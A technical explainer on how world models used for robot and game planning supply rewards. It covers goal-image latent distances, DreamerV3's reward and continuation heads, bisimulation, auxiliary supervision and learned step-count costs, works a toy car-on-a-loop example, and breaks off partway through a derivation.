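# Computing rewards from a world model: distance between states, recognition of danger and recognition of goals

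## What a world model must supply before a reward can be computed

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes in response to actions. In robotics and driving, it usually takes in camera images, compresses each one into a numerical description, and predicts how that description will change after a given action. An agent (the program that chooses the actions) can then compare the predicted results of several courses of action before trying any of them in the world, where a trial takes time and sometimes damages hardware.

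A world model outputs only predictions. A good world model of a car will predict the drive home and the drive into the ditch equally well, but neither prediction indicates which outcome is better. To choose between them, the agent needs a number for each outcome, called a reward, and someone has to provide the rule that computes it from the predicted states.

### The parts and their names

An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, typically a camera frame. The encoder is a neural network that turns an observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, which is a vector or a set of vectors. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a small encoder of about 5 million parameters that reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels to a single vector. The dynamics model, which many papers call the predictor, takes a latent state and an action $a_t$ and outputs the next latent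 state:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction, except that the first $\hat{z}$ is the encoding of the current frame. Since the output has the same form as the input, the dynamics model can take its own prediction and a second action as input, then repeat this with a third action, and so on. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model predicts, which is useful because the two can differ.

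A reward is a number that scores a state, or an action taken in a state, and higher is better. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Planning papers mostly minimise costs, while papers on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards) maximise rewards. Over many steps it is the total that counts, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard form:

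$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the same expected total, counted from that state onward. Reward and value can differ greatly. A car rolling towards a cliff edge is still undamaged, so its reward at that moment may be ordinary even though the value of its state is very low.

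The last part is the planner, the procedure that proposes action sequences, scores their rollouts and picks the best.

### From camera image to executed action

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a complete planning cycle on real hardware, a tabletop robot arm with a two-finger gripper. The developers trained the dynamics model on about 62 hours of video of such an arm, together with the gripper's position in each frame. They used no rewards, no task names and no record of whether an attempt had succeeded. To set the arm a task, a person supplies a goal image, a picture of the scene as it should look at the end. One cycle then runs like this:

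1. The camera takes a frame. The encoder turns the frame and the goal image into two latent states, each a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers apiece.
2. The planner draws candidate action sequences at random from Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. Each action consists of seven numbers: the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
3. The dynamics model rolls out every candidate and produces a predicted final state for each.
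4. The planner computes a cost for each candidate by adding up the absolute differences between its predicted final state and the goal's latent state.
5. The planner keeps the cheapest candidates, moves the mean and spread of the distributions to match them, and draws a fresh batch.
6. After several rounds the planner settles on the mean of the distributions. The arm executes the first action, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle starts again.

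This loop of drawing, scoring and refitting is called the cross-entropy method, and the candidates kept after each round are called elites. The method needs only the cost of each candidate, not a derivative, so a designer can use almost any cost function. It isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and Maes and colleagues note that it becomes harder to apply as the action space grows. Executing part of a plan and then planning again from a new observation is called model-predictive control. This limits the harm from prediction errors, which accumulate over a long rollout.

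All this takes a fair amount of computing. With 800 candidates per round and ten rounds, *V-JEPA 2* reports 16 seconds per action on one graphics card, for plans that were only a single action long. (Cosmos, a video-generating model that the same team tested as a comparison, took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates.) Maes and colleagues look further ahead with a much smaller model. Their planner draws 300 candidates and keeps 30 elites, for up to 30 rounds on a block-pushing task and 10 on the others. Each plan covers 25 steps of the environment, and the agent carries out the whole plan before it plans again. On the block-pushing task that comes to as many as 9,000 rollouts per plan, and the planner scores every one of them with the same short formula:

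$$C(\hat{z}_H) = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

This is the squared straight-line distance between $\hat{z}_H$, the last state of the rollout, and $z_g$, the encoded goal image. It is called a terminal cost because it depends only on the last state. Other systems use the same loop with different details. For mobile robots, *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) replans after every action and draws its candidates from a simple model of how a wheeled vehicle can move.

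### Why prediction does not rank outcomes

The training objective explains the gap. Maes and colleagues train their model to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual next latent states. They add a second term to stop the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but useless. An error of a given size counts the same whether the state is a parked car or a wreck, so training would be identical whichever one the designer preferred.

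*DINO-WM* (2024) shows the same thing in planning. It gave one world model the same starting image with several different goal images, and the planner produced a different plan for each. So a single dynamics model supports a different ranking for each goal. Oh counts this separation of "what the world does from what the agent wants" as an advantage, since the learned dynamics can be used for new tasks without retraining.

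The drawback is that the ranking of plans depends entirely on the cost. In *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), the cross-entropy method ranks candidates only by their latent distance to the goal. That distance is a crude way to compare images. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a raw cost that averages squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so patches that show the table count as much as those that show the object. If the cost is wrong, the planner can choose the wrong plan even when the model accurately predicts what that plan will do.

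Computing a usable reward therefore requires knowing three things about a predicted state: how far it is from another state (usually the goal), whether it is dangerous, and whether it is the goal.

Measuring distance, recognizing danger and recognizing goals are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others. A yes-or-no test of success gives the planner no guidance until a candidate plan reaches the goal, which is why Yu and colleagues call such a reward extremely sparse. A distance can guide the planner from far away, but it does not determine how close counts as arriving. In the reaching tests of *V-JEPA 2*, the gripper came within 4 centimetres of its target every time, which is close enough for hovering over a table but may be a complete miss for gripping the rim of a cup. A goal image shows where the agent should end up but not what is dangerous on the way, and a hazard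 such as a ditch beside the road may not appear in it.

The information needed to compute a reward can come from several sources. A programmer can write the reward by hand if the software has access to the true state, as in a simulator. For a simulated walking robot, the usual reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. A person can also label recorded states as "off the road" or "task done", and a network can learn to reproduce the labels. If the goal is given as an image, the encoder maps it to a latent state so that the planner can measure how far away it is. Logged experience can provide distances without labels, because the order of the recorded states shows how many actions the agent took to get from one to another.

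Outside a simulator, the true state is usually unavailable, so a robot or a car depends on the other three. These can include a lot of human knowledge about the task. For picking up an object and setting it down elsewhere, *V-JEPA 2* used three goal images in sequence (object grasped, object near its destination, object in place), switching from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The people who chose the images therefore supplied much of the knowledge of how to divide the task into stages. The arm succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box.

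### A car on a one-way loop

In a toy example small enough to work through by hand, a car moves on a one-way loop from A to B to C to G and back to A, and each move takes one action. G is the goal. At A the car can also turn into S, a skid. Every action from S leads to X, off the road, where the car stays whatever it does next. An encoder has given each state two latent coordinates.

| State | What it is | Latent coordinates | Possible next states |
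|---|---|---|---|
| A | on the road, with a choice of two moves | (0, 0) | B, S |
| B | on the road | (0, 2) | C |
| C | on the road | (3, 2) | G |
| G | the goal | (3, 0) | A |
| S | a skid | (2, 0) | X |
| X | off the road | (2, -1) | X |

The encoder supplies the coordinates, and a perfect dynamics model would predict the last column. A person wrote the second column, and the planner has no access to it. Without that column, the planner's only information about X is that the coordinates stop changing there.

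### From pain units to goal images

Early work treated reward as one more input to predict. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, which describes work from 1990, gave an agent dedicated "pain" and "pleasure" inputs beside its ordinary ones. A recurrent network (one that carries information over from earlier steps) learned to predict all of these inputs, and a second network, the controller, learned actions that would keep pain low. In an extension, the first network predicted the discounted sum of future pain, which amounts to a value function with the sign reversed. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it separately predicted two kinds of pain for bumping into the ends of the track and two for the pole falling over. Thrun, Möller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990) came closer to a modern planner. One network proposed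 a plan, which the system improved by gradient descent through a chain of world models before running it.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) brought the idea back to prominence with *World Models*. They recorded 10,000 random drives in a simple racing game, then trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and another to predict the next frame's 32. After that, they trained a controller with 867 parameters on the game's reward for covering the track quickly. The controller averaged 906 points over 100 trials, and the game counts as solved at 900. The world model, they write, "has no knowledge about the actual reward signals from the environment". The reward came from the game, which had full access to the car's actual position. In a second experiment, on a shooting game, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions, and the reward was the number of time steps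 it stayed alive.

Today's world models fall into two families. One trains without rewards and receives its goal afterwards. This approach goes back to Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which predict latent states instead of pixels. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises the proposal as planning without explicit reward modelling, although LeCun's design did include a separate module for costs. *DINO-WM*, *V-JEPA 2*, the model of Maes and colleagues and *RoboJEPA* (2026) all belong to this family. *RoboJEPA* measures how such models improve with more computing power, using data from many kinds of real robot, and still sets each task with a single goal image. These models can be given any goal that someone can photograph, but *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) points out that the agent moves toward the goal only if a lower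 latent distance reflects true progress.

The other family trains with a reward signal from the start. Dreamer, its best-known member, learns to predict from the latent state both the reward and whether the episode continues, as Oh explains, so each step of a rollout has a predicted reward. The small network that predicts the reward is called a reward head, and its predictions are for the task it was trained on.

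## Predicting reward directly from the learned state

The most direct way to get a reward from a world model is to train a network to predict it. This requires recorded experience with a reward at every step, which games and simulators supply automatically. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them.

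### The reward head and the continuation head

DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. A recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ from one step to the next, and the encoder combines this memory with the current image to produce $z_t$, a set of discrete variables. Two small networks take both $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. The reward head predicts the reward $r_t$ at that step, and the continuation head predicts a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, for instance because the player has died. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the previous version, which had a "discount predictor" for the same purpose.

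Both heads learn from stored experience. The reward head learns to predict the recorded reward, and the continuation head learns to predict the recorded flag. During training, the heads receive states that the encoder computed from real images. An imagined rollout has no images, so the dynamics model has to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, and the heads receive these predicted states instead. A separate loss term reduces the difference between the predicted and encoded states. If they still differ, the reward prediction can be wrong even though the head was accurate on every recorded state.

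A reward head with random initial weights can also predict large rewards that don't exist. Hafner and colleagues found that this delayed learning, so they initialize the head's output weights to zero.

### Encoding rewards of very different sizes

Some tasks pay a tenth of a point at a time and others pay thousands. With an ordinary squared error, the large rewards would swamp training. DreamerV3 therefore works on a compressed scale:

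$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1)$$

The second function undoes the first. The first function turns a reward of 10 into 2.40, a reward of 10,000 into 9.21, and a reward of −10 into −2.40. It barely changes rewards close to zero.

Rewards can also be random, so the same state sometimes gives a reward of 0 and sometimes 100. The head therefore outputs a probability for each of a fixed row of bins instead of a single number. The bins run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about ±485 million, and are close together near zero and far apart at the ends. The "two-hot" training target puts weight only on the two bins on either side of the true reward.

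If we assume for simplicity that the bins sit at symexp of the whole numbers, a reward of 10 falls between the bins at symexp(2) = 6.39 and symexp(3) = 19.09. The target assigns probability 0.716 to the first and 0.284 to the second, because 0.716 × 6.39 + 0.284 × 19.09 = 10. To turn the head's output back into a reward, the program multiplies each bin's position by its predicted probability and adds up the results.

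The loss compares only probabilities, so a reward of 10,000 does not cause larger updates than a reward of 10. Hafner and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. This encoding was among the more important techniques on average, though any single technique mattered only on some tasks. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) also reports that predicting rewards and returns by classification helped significantly across three benchmarks.

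### From predicted rewards to a return

DreamerV3 does not search for a plan while it acts. It uses imagined rollouts to train two more networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. The return of a rollout combines the outputs of the reward head, the continuation head and the critic:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right), \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T$$

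Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate of the future return, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to rewards later in the rollout rather than to that estimate. The calculation starts at the last imagined state, where only the critic's estimate is available, and works backwards.

The rollout covers 16 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.997. If every step gave the same reward, the predicted rewards inside the rollout would make up less than 5% of the return. The rest comes from the critic, which learned partly from predicted rewards, so errors in the reward head can also enter the return through the critic.

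A continuation flag of 0 removes everything after that step from the return, but this may not keep an agent away from danger. Suppose that in the example of the car on the one-way loop each move gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends both at the goal G and off the road at X. The route A, B, C, G takes three moves and has a return of about −2.99. The route A, S, X takes two moves and has a return of about −2.00, so an agent that maximises the return will drive off the road. It will do so even if both heads are perfectly accurate. To prevent this, the designer has to include a penalty for X in the reward.

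### How a small, decisive detail gets lost

A reward head can use only what the latent state contains. If the encoder drops a detail that the reward depends on, two situations with different rewards can get the same latent state, and the best prediction for both is an average of their rewards.

DreamerV3 learns its latent state mainly by reconstruction. A decoder has to rebuild the image from the state, so, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out, all information about the observation must pass through the state. Hafner and colleagues tested how much reconstruction contributes by stopping either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the representation, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This is plausible, since an image supplies thousands of numbers per step, while a reward is a single number and often zero.

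But a reconstruction loss gives every pixel the same weight, whatever it shows. If a decisive object covers 20 of an image's 10,000 pixels, a decoder that leaves it out still gets 99.8% of the pixels right. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, found this problem in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft that gives +1 for each new achievement and −0.1 for each lost health point. In the frames that DreamerV3 reconstructed worst, the reconstructions lacked diamonds and the arrows shot by skeletons, both of which matter for the reward.

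Burchi and Timofte kept the same kind of reward and continuation losses but replaced the single latent vector with a 4-by-4 grid. In DreamerV3, this cut the pixel error by more than half and raised the Crafter score from 34.9% to 40.4%. In their own model, which uses a transformer as its memory, the grid raised the score from 31.8% to 58.1%, above the 50.5% scored by human experts. This grid version made an iron pickaxe in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 0% for DreamerV3, but still collected diamonds in only 0.5%. It also used a different method of predicting the next state, so better perception may not account for all of the gain.

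A loss on the next latent state has a different weakness, which *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) describes as the problem of "slow features". Features that barely change from frame to frame, such as a background, are easy to predict, so an encoder can lower its loss by filling the latent state with them. On PointMaze, a navigation task, *DINO-WM* reached the goal in 80% of trials with the familiar background and in 48% after a large change in the background's colour gradient, although the maze worked as before.

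### Bisimulation

A reward loss has the opposite bias. It preserves any detail that affects the reward, however small, and does nothing to preserve the rest. On its own it preserves too little. Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 at G and 0 everywhere else. An encoder trained only to predict the current reward could map A, B, C, S and X to the same point, since all five give a reward of 0, and the agent could then no longer tell the road from the skid.

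Bisimulation adds the missing information about the future. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) traces the idea to work by Larsen and Skou in 1989. A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance. The version that Toso and colleagues use assumes a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) and averages over its actions:

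$$d(s, s') = |r(s) - r(s')| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s),\, P(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

The first term compares the rewards. In the second, $P(\cdot\mid s)$ is the distribution of next states, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When each state has only one successor, $W_1$ is the distance between the two successors, again measured with $d$.

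For the car, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that always turns from A to B. The car receives no reward from S or X onward, so $d(S, X) = 0$. Following the loop, the distances from X to the other states are 2.12 for A, 2.36 for B, 2.62 for C and 2.91 for G. The metric therefore puts the skid and the wreck together, although the car in S has not yet left the road, and puts both far from every state on the loop.

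*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) made this metric a training target for deep networks. Its method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, trains the encoder so that the distance between two latent states (the sum of absolute differences) matches their bisimulation distance. It uses no decoder, because that would force the encoder to keep irrelevant details. In *Deep Bisimulation Dreaming*, Ha, Kitt and Zheng replaced Dreamer's decoder with such a loss and tested it on balancing a pole in front of unrelated videos. It scored higher than ordinary Dreamer, but both scored far below the 600 points of a successful run, and results from one task are weak evidence.

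Toso and colleagues drop the reward term so that their model can train without rewards. Two latent states should then lie close together if their predicted successors do. The model's encoder sits on top of *DINO-WM*'s image features and shrinks each of the 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. On PointMaze, it succeeded in 78% of trials with the familiar background, and its success rate did not fall under the colour change that had sharply reduced *DINO-WM*'s. On PushT, a block-pushing task, with only 1,000 training samples, it did worse than *DINO-WM* under normal conditions (36% against 48%) but lost only 7.8% of its successes on average under visual changes, against 47.6%. Each condition had 50 trials, so small differences mean little.

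If the reward term is removed and $d$ also measures the distance between successors, the equation has only one bounded solution, a distance of 0 between all states, because nothing else in it separates them. Toso and colleagues add a term that keeps the latent states spread out. This term and the prediction loss therefore keep different states apart, and neither depends on what a task will reward.

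### Training on the quantities that decide success

Another way to preserve a decisive detail is to supervise it explicitly during training. *Supervise What Decides Success* starts from the fact that a benchmark judges success by physical quantities, for example by checking whether the robot's hand is within 2 cm of its goal position. On a cube-stacking task, a linear readout of the hand's position from the latent state of Maes and colleagues' model had a median error of 3.2 cm, which is too large to reliably distinguish a success from a near miss.

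The remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}} + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{d_k}\left(\overline{\lVert W_k z_t - p_t^{(k)}\rVert^2} + \overline{\lVert W_k \hat z_t - p_t^{(k)}\rVert^2}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}$ is the model's original loss, $p_t^{(k)}$ is the true value of the $k$-th quantity in the success criterion, $d_k$ is that quantity's number of dimensions, $\lambda_k$ is a weight, and the bars denote averages over frames. The same linear map $W_k$ has to recover the quantity from both the encoded state and the predicted one. After training, the developer discards $W_k$, and the planner still uses the ordinary latent distance to the goal image.

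With this loss on the hand, the readout error fell to 0.14 cm. The success rates, over 2,000 trials per task, changed by much less (in percentage points, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences):

| Task | Success without the loss | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 30.1% | −1.30 | −0.40 | +5.05* |
| Inserting a coffee pod | 34.0% | 0.00 | +3.90* | −0.60 |
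| Moving a cube | 68.5% | +0.25 | +3.40* | +3.25* |
| PushT | 91.5% | +2.00* | +0.20 | +3.50* |

Training on one quantity changed overall stacking success only slightly because larger gains and losses offset each other. Training on the hand alone raised success by 5.9 points in trials where only the hand had to move, but lowered it by 8.2 points where the arm also had to carry the cube. Training on the objects alone lowered success in the first kind of trial and raised it in the second. Training on one quantity can also make another harder to read from the learned state. With the hand alone, the readout error for the cube at the bottom of the stack rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm. Including every quantity in the criterion is advisable, as this never caused a significant loss, although it brought no gain on the coffee task.

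Each entry in the table comes from a single training run, and five stacking models trained on both quantities gained between 1.35 and 11.35 points. With frozen *V-JEPA 2* features, the method reduced success on stacking from 29.5% to 24.4%, even though the hand error fell from 1.18 to 0.58 cm. A position can be easy to decode and still contribute little to the latent distance, but reweighting the distance towards the hand did not restore the success rate, and the cause remains unknown.

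### Comparing only part of the latent state

Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, need no labels at all. They train the model of Maes and colleagues so that the most useful information for prediction moves to the front of the latent vector. In training, the predictor receives only the first $k$ coordinates of the current state but has to predict the complete next state. The cut-off $k$ varies, and early coordinates survive more cuts than late ones, so it pays to store useful information early. For each planning task, a small network chooses $k$ from the start and goal images. The cost then ignores everything after that point:

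$$C = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert \hat z_H - M_k z_g \rVert_2^2$$

$M_k$ sets all coordinates of the goal state $z_g$ after the $k$-th to zero, and the rollout that leads to $\hat z_H$ uses the same cut. The following success rates are averages over three training runs with 200 test episodes each, for a latent vector of at most 192 coordinates:

| Task | All 192 coordinates | Best fixed width | Adaptive | Average $k$ |
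|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 88.2% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 8 |
| PushT | 92.7% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 53 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 83.7% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 49 |
| Moving a cube | 68.7% | 72.3% | 79.0% | 16 |

The gain on Reacher is within the noise. The shorter comparison probably doesn't fully explain the other gains. On PushT, the same trained model did about as well with a fixed $k$ of 96 (95.8%). When Achituve and colleagues trained with fixed cut-off probabilities instead of learned ones, the best result on the cube task was 72.8%. So how the model learned to order its coordinates seems to matter at least as much as how many the planner compares.

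The coordinates are ordered by usefulness for prediction, not by relevance to a task. A background that differs between episodes but stays still within each one is highly predictable, and the objective does not keep it out of the front coordinates. A small object that rarely affects the next frame could end up in the coordinates that the planner does not use.

### One head, one task

A reward head avoids these doubts about relevance because its training data define what is relevant, but this also limits it to the task it was trained on. The head trained on reaching G will predict 0 at B, even if someone now wants the car to stop at B. A new task needs new reward labels, a new head and sometimes a new encoder. If bisimulation has merged S and X, no head added later can penalize damage at X but not at S, because both have the same latent state. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*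 (2026) concludes that bisimulation suits a known reward but is a poor basis for pretraining when the later task is unknown or may change.

A reward head can work well on imagined states within its task. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that Dreamer 4's reward model accurately identifies success in imagined Minecraft scenes. But outside games and simulators, someone has to supply reward labels for every task. This is the main reason to look for distances and success classifiers that work on a world model trained without rewards.

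## Why straight-line distance between learned states misleads, and how step counts correct it

A world model trained without rewards usually gets its cost from a goal image. The cost is the squared latent distance $C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$, where latent distance is the straight-line distance between two latent states, here the last predicted state and the encoded goal. A planner would do better with the step distance, the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from one state to the other, or infinity if no sequence of actions does. Yu and colleagues draw the same distinction when they sort goal-based rewards into spatial and temporal distances. The usual cost relies on latent and step distance roughly agreeing, so that a predicted state with a smaller latent distance to the goal is also fewer steps away from it. Nothing in the training of LeWorldModel, the model of Maes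 and colleagues, enforces this agreement.

### The wrong turn on the loop

The car on the one-way loop shows what happens when the assumption fails. Each state's distance to the goal G follows from the coordinates and the permitted moves:

| State | Squared latent distance to G | Step distance to G |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 13 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| S (skid) | 1 | infinite |
| X (off the road) | 2 | infinite |

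At A the car can move to B or to S. A planner that looks one action ahead chooses S because its cost is 1, while B's is 13. But S is a skid from which the car never reaches G. The correct move is to B, which has a higher cost than A, so moving there appears to take the car further from G.

Looking two actions ahead does not help, because the road then ends at C with a cost of 4 and the skid ends at X with a cost of 2. With three actions, the road reaches G, where the cost is 0, and the planner chooses correctly. A misleading cost is therefore harmless if the plan is long enough to contain the whole detour. But long plans are harder to search and accumulate prediction errors, so a distant goal often lies beyond the end of the plan. With step distance as the cost, looking one action ahead is enough, because the cost is then 2 for the road and infinite for the skid.

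### Learning step counts from recordings

Outside a toy example nobody has a table of step distances. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, therefore train a replacement for the latent distance on the step counts in recordings. They keep the encoder and the dynamics model frozen, meaning that the weights no longer change, and add a small network that they call a trajectory reachability metric (TRM). The recipe is short:

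1. Pick a recorded episode and draw a separation $\Delta$, anywhere from one step to the full length of the episode. Then draw a starting frame and pair it with the frame $\Delta$ steps later.
2. Encode both frames and put the two latent states, $z_i$ and $z_j$, in random order. Each is a vector of 192 numbers.
3. Join them with their difference into one input, $[z_i,\ z_j,\ z_i - z_j,\ |z_i - z_j|]$.
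4. Pass the input through a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and an output that cannot be negative.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that its output matches $\Delta$, which is divided by 224 to keep the numbers small. The loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones.
6. Train on 100,000 pairs for 20 passes, and keep the version with the lowest error on separate validation pairs.

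The planner then uses the network's output for the predicted end state and the goal as its cost:

$$C_{\text{TRM}} = m_\phi(\hat z_H, z_g)$$

The search procedure stays the same, and training the network took about seven minutes on one graphics card. The result is called a metric, but it is not constrained to satisfy the triangle inequality or to give the same value in both directions, so it is not a metric in the mathematical sense.

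The labels are rough because the recorded number of steps is larger than the minimum if the agent wandered between two frames. Li and colleagues compared the labels with the true path length between the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 across 100,000 pairs, but only 0.20 among pairs 76 to 100 steps apart. So the labels separate near pairs from far ones quite well, but they are poor at ranking pairs that are all far apart.

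### Results in two rooms

Li and colleagues ran their main test in TwoRoom, where the agent moves between two rooms through a doorway. It has 50 actions to get within 16 pixels of its goal. They chose 100 pairs of starts and goals that lie far apart, half of them in the same room and half across the wall. Besides LeWorldModel they tested PLDM, a similar model that Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, had introduced. The success rates are averages over three training runs:

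| Cost | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 7.0% | 32.7% |
| TRM | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| TRM trained on shuffled labels | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the 96.7%, Li and colleagues removed every recorded episode that contained one of the test's starts or goals, so the network could not have memorised them. The last row uses the same network and frame pairs, but with the step counts randomly reassigned. It failed completely, so just any learned cost would not have helped.

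LeWorldModel's 7.0% score applies only to distant goals. It is the average of three runs, which scored 16%, 5% and 0%. On an easier set of 40 goals, the same models scored between 52.5% and 57.5%.

### Position is in the state but hardly affects the distance

The detour through the doorway can't be the main problem here, because latent distance also failed on goals in the same room, where the direct path is open. LeWorldModel reached only 10.0% of the same-room goals. PLDM reached 4.0% of them, compared with 61.3% of the goals across the wall.

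Li and colleagues also checked whether the encoder had kept the agent's position. They fitted a linear readout, a matrix $W$ that turns a latent state into horizontal and vertical coordinates. It explained 99.8% of the variation in position ($R^2 = 0.998$), with a typical error of about 1.8 pixels, so the latent state contains the position almost perfectly.

That leaves the weight that position has in the distance. Let $d = \hat z_H - z_g$ be the difference between the predicted end state and the goal. It splits into a part that the readout uses and a remainder that it ignores:

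$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \lVert P_W d \rVert^2 + \lVert (I - P_W)\, d \rVert^2, \qquad P_W = W^\top (W W^\top)^{\dagger}\, W$$

$P_W$ projects $d$ onto the two directions used by $W$ to compute the position, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. Across the candidates, position accounted for 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance, less than the 1.04% that two of 192 directions would contribute if all counted equally. Landing exactly on the goal therefore lowers a typical candidate's cost by less than 1%, which ordinary variation in the other 190 directions can easily outweigh.

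Li and colleagues then planned with each part separately, on 40 goals at matched distances. Planning succeeded 90.8% of the time with the position part alone, and 1.7% of the time with either the remainder alone or the full latent distance. For one of the models, they also tried a larger search, with 1,000 candidates instead of 300 and twice as many rounds, but success stayed at 2.5%.

The planner reached 90.8% of the goals even though the position part is still a straight-line distance and contains no information about the wall. Half of the goals were in the other room, so the planner must have reached most of those too. Each plan covers 25 actions, which is probably enough to get through the doorway and near the goal, just as three actions were enough on the loop. Most of the improvement in TwoRoom can therefore come from giving position more weight, without any knowledge of routes.

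TRM does increase that weight. Its output is 3.4 to 4.5 times as sensitive to the two position directions as it would be if it treated all directions equally. But it does not depend on them alone. When Li and colleagues removed the position part from the difference between the states, TRM still ordered candidates almost as well. The other directions evidently contain useful information that straight-line distance cannot capture.

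A second task, TopoNav, is a better test of detours. It is a grid maze with two walls, each with a single gap, and its hand-built latent states consist mostly of the agent's position. Every test goal is at least 18 steps away, by a route at least 1.45 times as long as the straight line, and each plan covers only 12 steps. Planning with latent distance succeeded in 15.0% of episodes, and planning with TRM succeeded in 87.5%. However, in every round of the search, Li and colleagues included the shortest route and 11 variations of it among the 256 candidates. The result therefore shows that TRM can pick out a good route when one is among the candidates, but a planner that had to find the route unaided might do worse.

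### Auditing the ranking of candidates

A planner can fail because it never drew a good candidate or because it drew one and ranked it too low, and its success rate doesn't distinguish the two. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues draw 300 action sequences once for each test episode and score the same 300 with every cost function. They then run each sequence in the simulator and measure the true path length that remains to the goal, which gives the correct ranking.

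They report two numbers. One is the rank correlation between the cost and the true remaining path. The other is the position of the truly best candidate in the cost's ranking, where 0% is the top of the list. For one trained LeWorldModel and the 100 distant goals, the averages were:

| Cost | Rank correlation | Position of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.02 | 31.7% |
| TRM with shuffled labels | 0.12 | 34.0% |
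| TRM | 0.73 | 3.9% |
| Distance between positions from the linear readout | 0.86 | 0.6% |

Good candidates were available, but latent distance ranked the best one about 95th on average, too low to be among the 30 elites that shape the next round. TRM ranked it about 12th. The training data for the TRM in this table included the test episodes. With those episodes removed, the averages over three models were somewhat weaker, at 0.58 and 5.5%.

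The readout ranks candidates better than TRM does, but training it requires the agent's true coordinates, while TRM needs only the order of the frames. Those coordinates are available in a simulator but usually not on a robot with only a camera.

### Why latent distance flattens far from the goal

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, give another reason why latent distance fails over long distances. They consider pairs of states from the same trajectory, an earlier state $X$ and a state $Y$ that comes $k$ steps later, and expand the average squared distance between them:

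$$D(k) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - Y \rVert^2 = B(k) - 2\,q(k)$$

$B(k)$ combines the squared difference between the average earlier state and the average later state with the spread of each group. $q(k)$ measures how strongly the two states vary together, as the sum of their covariances over all coordinates. The planner depends on how much the distance changes between a separation of $k$ steps and one of $k + \Delta$:

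$$D(k+\Delta) - D(k) = \big[B(k+\Delta) - B(k)\big] - 2\,\big[q(k+\Delta) - q(k)\big]$$

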